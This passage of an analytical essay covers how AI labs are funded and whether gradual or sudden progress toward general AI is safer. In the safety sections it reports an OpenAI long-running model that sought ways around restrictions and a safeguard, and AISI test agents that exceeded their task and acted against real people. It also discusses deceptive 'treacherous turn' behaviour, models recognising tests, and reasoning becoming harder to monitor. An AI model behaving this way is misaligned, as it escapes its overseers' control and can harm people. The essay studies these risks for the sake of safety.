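Scale is a real benefit, although businesses can provide it too. User feedback is harder to value, because people know whether they enjoyed an answer but often misjudge whether it was right. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained an update to its GPT-4o model. The new version's answers were so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days and later concluded that the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

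For the abilities that matter most to general AI, other kinds of feedback seem more useful than consumer feedback. Recent models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers don't need many people to rate it. Consumers could become more important if the next step is learning from long, messy, everyday tasks that computers can't check. Even then, a company would learn more from a customer who gives its model a week's work and checks the result than from one who asks it for a recipe.

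## Funding AI research without a product to sell

A company that expects general AI to depend on one decisive discovery may have little to sell until it makes that discovery, so it needs patient funding from investors, a parent company that makes its profits elsewhere, donors or governments. Investors have been surprisingly willing to provide it, and two laboratories with no product have raised about $8 billion between them, mostly on their founders' reputations.

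### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product" and said that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressures. Hetzner (2024) noted that it wasn't clear how the founders would pay the bills or earn investors a return, and it still isn't. When Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how SSI would make money, he replied that the company was focusing on research and the answer would "reveal itself". Altman gave investors a similar answer about OpenAI in 2019.

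SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of that interview. In July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, added what NVIDIA (2026) describes only as a "substantial investment". Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that it was worth $5 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), SSI has raised more than $7 billion and has a valuation of $32 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" and that the new money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Even if its rivals tripled their compute in that time, SSI's compute would more than triple relative to theirs.

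Nvidia says it invested after SSI gave it a rare look at the research. This is some evidence that the research is promising, since Nvidia employs people who can judge it. But Nvidia has another reason to invest, because SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. If SSI spent $4 billion of a $5 billion investment on chips that cost Nvidia $1.2 billion to make, Nvidia would get a $5 billion stake for a net outlay of $2.2 billion. The discount disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else at the same price, which seems likely during a shortage.

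In August 2026 SSI seemed about to release a model. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at another of SSI's investors, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, but he didn't say whose it was. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicted a launch within days and repeated rumours that the model could keep learning while people used it.

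By early December SSI had apparently still released nothing, so outsiders have no model, paper or test result to judge whether it has made the discovery it was set up to make. This doesn't show that the research has failed, since the expected release date came from an investor and not from the company.

### How long investors can wait

Investors in a company like SSI can lose everything, and they also need a larger prize the longer they wait:

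value needed on success = value today × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ chance of success

Suppose investors value SSI at $32 billion, want an average return of 20% a year, and give it a 10% chance of success. If SSI sells no more shares, the value it would need to reach depends heavily on when it succeeds.

| Years until success | Value SSI would need to reach |
|---|---|
| 5 | $0.8 trillion |
| 10 | $2.0 trillion |
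| 15 | $4.9 trillion |
| 20 | $12.3 trillion |

Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. If it takes 5, SSI could justify the investment at a valuation rather lower than OpenAI's, which is nearly $1.4 trillion. If it takes 20, SSI would have to become worth more than any company in history. General AI might well be worth that much, but SSI would have to keep a good part of the value while rivals tried to copy its discovery.

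Investors can also get their money back without general AI, as Character.AI's investors did when Google paid for its founders and technology. Globes has reported that SSI turned down an offer from Meta, which then hired Gross. These cases suggest that a famous research team is worth something to a larger company even if its main project fails, so the gamble is less extreme than the table suggests.

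Globes reports that some of SSI's investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Sutskever told Patel that SSI might give up its plan to go straight to superintelligence if the research takes a long time, or because people understand a powerful AI much better by seeing it work than by reading an essay about it. He said that even if SSI keeps to the plan, it would release its system gradually.

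### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun has made a similar bet in Paris. He left Meta in late 2025 after 12 years and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) to build world models. In March 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The new investors, who include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos' investment office, therefore own about 23% of the company. AMI Labs had about a dozen employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*.

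VKTR reports that AMI Labs has no product or revenue and admits that it expects neither in the near term. The company will spend its first year on research, and LeCun has indicated that useful products are years away, according to Futurum's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*. Fortune (2025) reported that the high valuation of a company without revenue had added to worries about a bubble.

Still, AMI Labs has a more visible route to revenue than SSI. It is working with Nabla, a healthcare company that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, used to run. According to VentureBeat, they hope to use world models to simulate the complex operations of a clinic or hospital and reduce the mental load on staff. LeCun expects his methods to improve in steps over several years, so a limited world model could be useful to a hospital or factory long before it counts as general AI. AMI Labs therefore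 needs investors to fund it until it has a first product, whereas SSI's original plan depends on investors until it builds superintelligence.

### Google's profits and DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. They first raised money from investors, then sold the company to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis has explained the sale mostly as a way to get on with the research, because Google had far more compute than DeepMind could buy and he would no longer have to keep raising money. He has recalled Larry Page, Google's cofounder, arguing that he could spend many years building a company like Google or use the one Page had already built.

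DeepMind then lost money on a scale that few investors would have accepted at the time. Its British accounts show losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Another Google company also waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. That year's loss was less than 2% of the $34 billion profit that Google's parent company, Alphabet, made in the same year. DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, but nearly all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit is weak evidence of what outside customers would have paid.

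In those years DeepMind produced AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and AlphaFold won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Neither system made much money, and a company that depended on sales would probably have stopped well before AlphaFold 2. Google's funding therefore suited a programme whose results were uncertain and mostly hard to sell.

This lasted about nine years. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's long attempt to gain more independence. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and gave Hassabis the job of building the models behind its products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying publication of strategically important work on generative AI by six months.

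Google could still afford pure research. In 2024 its advertising brought in about $265 billion and Alphabet's profit was $100 billion, about five times OpenAI's research and development budget for 2025. However, chatbots had begun to threaten the search business that earned the money. A rich parent company can wait a long time for a discovery, but it will want its best researchers back if a competitor's product endangers its profits.

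### The hedge fund behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory known for strong, cheap open-weight models, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who cofounded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls made them hard to get. Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise money, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of funds.

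The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" puts the cost of the model's final training run at about $5.6 million, a figure it says excludes earlier research and experiments. That figure made the hedge fund's support look more than sufficient, but SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the servers available to DeepSeek had cost around $1.6 billion in total.

Whether a hedge fund can still pay for AI research depends on the size of the research programme. High-Flyer has reportedly managed $8 billion to $10 billion in recent years. Suppose a fund with $10 billion charges its clients 1% a year plus a fifth of their gains. Before costs, it earns $500 million in a year when its investments rise by 20%, and $100 million in a year when they don't rise at all.

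A good year's fees would therefore cover about twice what MiniMax was spending on research in 2025. This could fund an efficient laboratory that stays a few months behind the leaders and learns from their results, but not a training run like the one behind GPT-6 Astra, which used more than 100,000 chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, those chips alone would cost $3 billion, or six good years of fees. The fund's income also depends on the stock market, so it could fall just when a promising method was ready for a large test.

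### Tesla as a "cash cow"

In February 2018 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's largest donor and co-chair, emailed Altman, Brockman and Sutskever a proposal that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, wrote the proposal, and Musk added that Karpathy was exactly right. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it.

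Karpathy reasoned that OpenAI was burning cash and could never raise enough under its existing funding model to compete seriously with Google, which he called an $800 billion company. Building a product from scratch would take attention away from research, and investors might push the company in the wrong direction. Tesla already made cars, and with OpenAI's help it might have working self-driving software in two or three years, sell many more cars and use the income to pay for AI on Google's scale.

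The plan was weak because Tesla had no cash to spare. It lost nearly $2 billion in 2017 and about $1 billion in 2018. The profits were supposed to come from self-driving, which was itself an unsolved research problem and took much longer than Karpathy expected. Google's advertising, by contrast, was already making money when Google bought DeepMind. OpenAI's other leaders rejected the proposal, and Musk left the board that month.

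In his email, Karpathy was right about the amount of money OpenAI needed, but wrong that Tesla was the only plausible source of lasting funds on Google's scale within a decade. Less than five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which attracted customers and far more investment.

### Donations and public money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. When its founders announced it in December 2015, its backers said they had committed $1 billion. The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little more than $90 million from other donors, according to the account OpenAI published in 2024. At its 2025 rate of research spending, OpenAI would spend that total in less than three days.

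The founders changed their minds about donations in 2017, when they worked out how much compute general AI might need. They concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Musk was even more pessimistic, and wrote to them in December 2018 that several hundred million dollars would not be enough. Their conclusion seems reasonable. A very rich donor could give a few billion dollars once, but hardly anyone could do it every year, and donors can't expect to profit if the project succeeds.

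Small grants have worked much better for finding new ideas than for scaling them up. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began supporting Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and other neural network researchers in 2004, when most of the field had lost interest in their approach. Hinton's group at the University of Toronto later trained AlexNet on two graphics chips. If general AI needs another idea of this kind, a few million dollars of public money might be enough to find it.

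Government computers are still small compared with those of the leading companies. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 AI chips, about a twentieth of the number behind Astra. This is plenty for testing many new methods, but it might not be enough to show whether one works better than existing methods at very large scale.

Governments could spend much more on AI research. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American national income in their most expensive year. The same share today would be more than $120 billion, over six times what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Neither project had to sell anything, but both had a definite goal and a rival to beat. A government is more likely to spend that much after someone has shown that a method works, as physicists had with nuclear fission,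 than while researchers are still looking for one.

### The argument that revenue steers research

Karpathy's worry about products has become one of the main arguments for laboratories like SSI. Customers pay for better versions of what they already use, so a company that depends on them will give its scarce chips and best engineers to those improvements. People exploring unfamiliar methods get what is left. If general AI needs one of those methods, the field may take longer to reach it, however much AI companies earn in the meantime.

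Sutskever used part of this argument to explain how SSI could compete with much richer companies. He told Patel that those companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and that they also need sales staff, as well as engineers and researchers to work on product features. After subtracting these, he said, "the difference becomes a lot smaller". Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending more each year on experiments alone than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI has to divide that spending among many more projects.

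Figures on compute support Patel's main point. Epoch AI estimates that research took about 74% of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025, so serving customers had not crowded out research. But these totals don't separate a search for a new way to learn from an experiment to make a coding assistant slightly more reliable. If a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was exploratory, that part came to $500 million. SSI could have matched that amount each year for several years with its first $3 billion. Sutskever's claim is therefore plausible for the kind of research he cares about, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research compute is exploratory.

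Spending on exploratory research can also rise while its share of the budget falls. OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 was almost two and a half times its 2024 level, so the company could have cut exploration's share from 20% to just over 8% and still spent as much on it as before. A laboratory with no revenue might devote its whole budget to exploration and still do less of it than a large company that spends only a small share of its budget on it.

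More funding doesn't guarantee a wider variety of ideas. Sutskever thinks the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas". Ten companies that each spend $1 billion exploring similar ideas may be less likely to find a missing method than ten small groups that disagree with one another. The lack of variety seems to be a better reason to criticise the industry than the amount it spends.

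Even a patient company might choose the safer project, because rivals copy discoveries quickly. Suppose it can use some compute either to improve a coding agent, which will certainly bring in $1 billion, or to look for a new method, with a 5% chance of finding one worth $50 billion. On average the search is worth $2.5 billion. But if rivals soon copy the method and the company keeps only a fifth of the value, the search is worth $0.5 billion to it, less than the coding agent. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a general version of this argument in 1962 to explain why markets underinvest in research. It also applies to SSI, and presumably helps explain the company's secrecy.

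### Reasoning models as a counterexample

The best evidence against the argument that product companies are slower to explore is that OpenAI developed reasoning models when it already had a very popular product. It released its first, o1, in September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT, although customers had not asked for a chatbot that took longer to answer. The method changed the rate of progress across the field. DeepSeek, which was backed by a hedge fund and had no comparable product, published a similar model about four months later. It had OpenAI's example to follow, so at least in this case the product company wasn't slower to explore.

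However, the case is less clear than it looks. OpenAI's research money still came from investors in 2024, so customers did not pay for o1. NVIDIA credits Sutskever with leading the work that made reasoning models possible, and he did some of it before OpenAI had much ChatGPT revenue to protect. Jerry Tworek, another leader of OpenAI's reasoning work, left in January 2026 and said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. The following month, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Financial Times that most of the company's compute still went to long-term, foundational research.

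Reasoning was also a fairly easy breakthrough for a product company to accept. Developers could add it to the models they already had, measure the improvement in mathematics and programming, and sell the result within months. A company would find it much harder to accept a method that required starting again and did worse than current models for several years. LeCun's world models are closer to that kind of method. Fortune reports that he left Meta as it was turning towards more powerful language models under a new chief AI officer, and Meta agreed to work with AMI Labs but not to invest in it.

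Meta's advertising business was extremely profitable, so the company didn't need to sell AI to pay for LeCun's research. Google didn't need AI revenue either when it moved DeepMind into product work. Competition over AI products drove the shift toward product work at both companies. SSI's investors may exert similar pressure if a rival seems to be getting ahead. Avoiding revenue therefore protects exploratory research only as long as its funders are also willing to ignore that competition.

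Revenue does seem to affect the cost of a large experiment. For Anthropic in 2025, $1 billion of serving compute supported roughly $1.7 billion in sales. When chips are short and customers are waiting, a company that diverts $1 billion of compute from customers to test a strange new method gives up those sales. The same test costs SSI $1 billion. A successful product company can afford many more such tests than SSI can, but its managers have a stronger reason to refuse each one.

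## What a gradual or sudden path means for safety

A company that sells a series of products has repeated chances to find out what goes wrong with them. OpenAI has built its safety policy on this advantage of the gradual path. If general AI instead arrives in one jump, its developers may have only one chance, with no similar system to learn from beforehand.

OpenAI's March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive at one moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could only practise for the moment, by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Its policy, which it calls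 iterative deployment, is to release successively stronger systems so that developers and society learn from each before the next.

Sam Altman had already defended the policy in 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right", and to give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low. He also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even if it began slowly.

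The argument has three premises:

1. If progress is gradual, dangerous failures appear first in weaker systems, which can do less harm.
2. Weaker systems resemble stronger ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over.
3. People have time to act on each lesson before the next system arrives.

If all three are true, releasing each system makes the later ones safer, as long as competition and commercial pressure don't stop companies from acting on what they learn.

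### Whether failures appear early

Real use reveals failures that tests miss. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a million real tasks should produce about a hundred examples.

OpenAI had an experience of this kind in 2026 with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted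 actions, and those they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access.

This is a good example of learning from use, but it doesn't fit the first premise very well. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept looking for a way around it. Years of experience with the earlier models could not have revealed this failure, because it came with the new model's persistence. The model was also strong enough to have recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The harm stayed small mainly because OpenAI had given few people access and was watching closely.

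In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that rapid progress has outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk. A policy of learning from releases therefore starts too late unless developers treat their own internal use as the first release.

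### Whether the lessons carry over

OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that the changes in OpenAI's future systems would always be so small (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

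Trager's doubt still applies when scores improve smoothly, because capability can stay close to its trend while the underlying method changes completely. For safety, a change in method can matter as much as a jump in capability. The transformer replaced the LSTM without a large jump at the time, but a developer who had spent years studying how LSTMs fail would still have had to start much of that work again.

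Some failures may appear only once a system is able to evade correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI has aims its developers would not approve of, and can work out that they will retrain it if they notice. It then has a reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it, so its good behavior up to that point would not be evidence of good aims.

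Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a system is trustworthy if an untrustworthy system can recognise the test. Suppose we initially give a system a 50% chance of being trustworthy, and a trustworthy system always passes. If an untrustworthy system fails nine times out of ten, a pass raises the chance that the system is trustworthy to 91%. If an untrustworthy system can recognise the test and fails only one time in ten, a pass raises that chance to just 53%. Thousands more tests of the same kind add little evidence if it can recognise them all.

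Gradualists can reply that deception is a skill too, so an AI's first attempts should be clumsy. An AI that is bad at judging when it can get away with something will get caught. OpenAI's long-running model fits this reply, because in at least one case it openly described, both to its user and in its reasoning, what it was doing to get past a safeguard. But developers must be able to see these attempts, and much of that ability comes from reading a model's written reasoning.

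In March 2026, developers' ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning looked fairly secure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, so they would presumably struggle to hide anything there. Eight months later, another OpenAI team, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Their measures are imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

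Tests outside the company had similar results. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used interviews with 25 experts to identify ways oversight might get worse. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening by December, some faster than the institute had expected.

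The March result was correct, but it would have been a mistake to rely on it as a lasting fact about reasoning models. The institute found the decline by testing one model after another, which still gives gradualists some comfort. When progress is gradual, people can see a safeguard weakening before it fails, whereas after a sudden jump they might discover the weakening only when the safeguard fails.

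### Gradual progress can still be quick

The third premise is about calendar time, which a smooth curve doesn't guarantee. The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow while people respond to a problem. The first two rates are its long-run and recent growth rates, and the third is the rate if AI's help with research doubled the pace again.

| Time people need to respond | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Every 110 days | Every 55 days |
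|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| One year | 3.6 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| Three years | 48 times | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |

None of these columns contains a jump. A capable organisation needs roughly two months to respond to an internal problem. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its security tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could resume most of the paused tests by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Laws take much longer. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. At the recent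 pace, a law that took as long would apply to models with time horizons about a thousand times as long as its drafters had in mind.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a similar argument by one of its staff. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI treats "continuous" as if it meant slow and manageable. OpenAI expects the transformation to start within a few years, and the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. The reply takes this to mean centuries of change in a few years, which is a little unfair, because OpenAI said when the change would start, not how long it would take. Still, the reply's main point, that being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it safe, is correct.

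According to the summary in *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, Google DeepMind's 2025 report on AGI safety assumes that general capabilities won't jump as long as compute and research effort rise smoothly. But it accepts that acceleration could leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react, so AI will have to speed up the safety work too. OpenAI also hopes to use AI to make stronger AI safe, but says this is not yet proven. The MIRI reply objects that nobody knows whether an AI able to solve the problem will come before one able to cause a catastrophe. If the dangerous system comes first, the plan fails even if capabilities grow smoothly.

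A different answer is to slow down deliberately. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects companies to automate AI research soon, has proposed a "Plan A" that would replace the race between developers with roughly a decade of slower, more open development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. This would provide the time assumed in the third premise, but only if rival companies and governments agreed to it.

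There may also be more time than METR's curve suggests. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the models can do. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise every 110 days. This is a good reason to expect slow disruption in jobs and institutions. Slow change gives less protection against a criminal who can use a new model on the day it comes out, or against a failure inside the laboratory that built it.

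### What happened with GPT-2

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gives GPT-2 as an example of the caution that came from its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. When it announced the language model in February 2019, it at first withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. GPT-2 was weak by later standards and could write a few good paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. Critics called the decision to withhold it a publicity stunt.

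Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, said that this rewrote history. He said none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he called entirely consistent with iterative deployment.

OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then other researchers had built similar models, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could probably have released the full model sooner, but it could not have known this in February. It used the nine months to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it.

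OpenAI seems to have changed its description of the episode slightly. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which the view that the path to general AI is sudden led to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". The statement now refers to "outsized caution" and adds that OpenAI *initially* didn't release the model.

Brundage's larger worry was that a company which remembers its past caution as a mistake may start demanding overwhelming evidence of immediate danger before it delays anything. That would weaken iterative deployment, which depends on people taking small warnings seriously. The GPT-2 release suggests that a company can believe in gradual progress and still hold a model back for a few months.

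### The overhang argument for building early

Some gradualists also argue that developing AI sooner is safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for progress after it to be slow. His reasons were that developers would find it easier to coordinate and that there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less unused compute.

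The overhang argument is that it is better to build stronger models while compute is scarce, and to use additional compute as it arrives, than to wait. Chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone uses them to train stronger models. If developers wait, the gap grows between the systems they have built and the systems they could build. When the wait ends, someone can use all the accumulated compute at once, and capability jumps past the intermediate systems that people could have learned from.

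The size of the danger depends on how much computing power becomes available during the wait. Suppose the price of computing power halves every two years and developers stop training larger models for five years. The same budget would then buy about 5.7 times as much compute, equal to about 15 months of growth at the recent rate of fourfold a year. That jump would be unwelcome but hardly explosive. If companies instead kept expanding their data centres fourfold every year to serve customers, their total computing power would grow about a thousandfold over the five years.

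History offers little support for a large rebound after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports no good example among several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed, although speeds never quite returned to the old trend.

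AI Impacts suggests some reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely, investors and talented people move to other fields, and demand for the main input falls. The last reason is only partly convincing for AI today, because companies would still want chips to run the models they already have.

Another case in the same study is more worrying for people who expect a breakthrough. Progress in optical cables paused because the next generation needed three changes to work together, then quickly caught up with its earlier trend. AI Impacts sets this case aside because no outside restriction caused the pause, but it closely resembles a situation in which the missing method for general AI arrives after the data centres have been built.

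The overhang argument is weak in that situation. If today's methods can't lead to general AI, training larger models with them leaves the overhang in place for the method that can. It also attracts money for more chips, which the new method could use. Building early therefore makes a later jump smaller only if the gradualists are right about the path.

Critics also point out that the laboratories have been adding to the supply of compute. In February 2024, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) covered Altman's reported plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips. Lovely objected in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that, by Altman's own reasoning from a year earlier, a larger supply of chips would make the transition more dangerous. Lovely later added, in a LessWrong discussion of the article, that OpenAI had secured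 up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. OpenAI has since designed its own chip for running models, which Sarah Friar presents in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* as part of a strategy to improve chips, models and products together.

Defenders in the same discussion answered that chips are dangerous when they pile up unused. They argued that if developers use each new chip immediately, they see what each increase in compute does, and progress stays continuous. One commenter who works on AI chips added that designers specialise the chips for current kinds of network, so a very different method might not run well on them.

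This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a company can move chips already in use to a new task. Final training runs took only about $0.5 billion of the nearly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. If OpenAI had found a much better method, it could in principle have stopped everything else and made those runs about 14 times as large, an increase that would take nearly two years at the recent rate of growth. The chips' specialised design might prevent this, but nobody can be sure without knowing the new method.

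Altman's argument about coordination has held up a little better. A handful of companies can agree on limits more easily than dozens can. But open-weight models are now only a few months behind the leading closed models, so the period when a few companies could set limits among themselves may be ending.

### Building out of public view

Sutskever founded SSI on nearly the opposite strategy. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and to keep its safety work ahead of its capability work. This makes some sense if a breakthrough is what matters. Developers learn little from releasing weak systems if the strong one works differently, and the releases give rivals ideas and make them hurry.

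However, secrecy can make a system's arrival sudden even if the technology improved smoothly. SSI's researchers might watch a system get better every week for two years, but everyone else would encounter it all at once. Governments, hospitals and banks would have had no practice with anything like it. Outsiders also could not check the company's tests. Internal use can cause harm before anyone outside knows the system exists, as the failures at OpenAI and AISI suggest.

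Dwarkesh Patel raised a related objection with Sutskever in a November 2025 interview. Planes became safer and the Linux operating system more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Patel could not think of a technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. Sutskever said that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and ahead of time, partly so that people could see what it can do. He predicted that AI companies would become much more cautious about safety once their systems began to feel powerful.

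Sutskever's shift matters because he still expects general AI to need a new method. He compared the system he has in mind to a brilliant and eager teenager, who knows rather little at first and learns one job after another once released. With iterative deployment, OpenAI hopes to learn from a weak system how to make a different, stronger one safe. SSI would instead release the dangerous system itself gradually, learning from it while restricting what it could do. This avoids the doubt about whether lessons from one system apply to another, but leaves much less room for error. It also makes testing before release less informative, because a year of learning after release will change the system.

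### Which safety measures depend on the path

Some precautions are useful on every path, so people can take them without first choosing a single view of progress. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences, of which making models safe is only one. They call resilience the most neglected and want it to become central. Resilience is society's ability to limit damage and recover when something goes wrong, such as hospitals being able to work without their computers or companies fixing software flaws quickly. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a defence that works only if every developer is careful would not be enough.

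Resilience is sensible to build under uncertainty because it doesn't require anyone to predict which model will fail or how. But it takes years to build, so people have to start well before a fast or sudden change. It would also help little against a system that could overcome every defence at once, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

Theoretical work done in advance is more useful if progress is sudden. When progress is gradual, researchers usually learn more from experiments on real systems. Before a sudden jump, they may have no relevant system to experiment on, and theory is one of the few ways to prepare. However, they may spend years on a problem that the eventual system doesn't have.

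The table compares five measures on three paths. "Sudden" means a jump to a far more capable system with no close predecessor.

| Measure | Gradual, over many years | Fast but continuous | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | High value: others can fix the problem before the next system arrives | Good value if reports come out within days or weeks | Low value beforehand, because the important failures have not happened yet |
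| Staged release | High value: each stage reveals problems at small scale | High value if developers make the stages long enough to learn from | Some value: it limits access, but may not contain a system that can evade control |
| Testing before release | High value: experience with real use keeps improving the tests | Good value if testing starts during development and developers keep updating the tests | Possibly the only warning, but unreliable if the system can recognise a test |
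| Societal resilience | High value, with time to build it | High value for whatever people have built in advance | Some value against limited harm, little against a system that overwhelms all defences |
| Advance theoretical work | Modest value, since experiments often teach more | Good value, because there is little time to start from nothing | High value if it addresses the right problem, otherwise very little |

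## How dependence on revenue affects safety

Staged release and longer testing improve safety on almost every path to general AI, but they postpone sales. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's current pace, and a new model would raise that by a fifth. Holding the model back for two months to fix a safety problem costs about $1.7 billion in revenue. The company still owes nearly all its promised chip payments, so most of the loss comes out of research or reserves. It loses more if customers switch to a rival in the meantime and don't come back.

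Each company might prefer that they all test for longer, but a company loses if it is the only one to do so. Critics of commercial AI think this leads companies to take more risk than any of them would take without competitors. Defenders answer that revenue gives careful companies influence and independence, and that customers don't want dangerous products.

### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the critics' worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, and the highest score wins:

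score = c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

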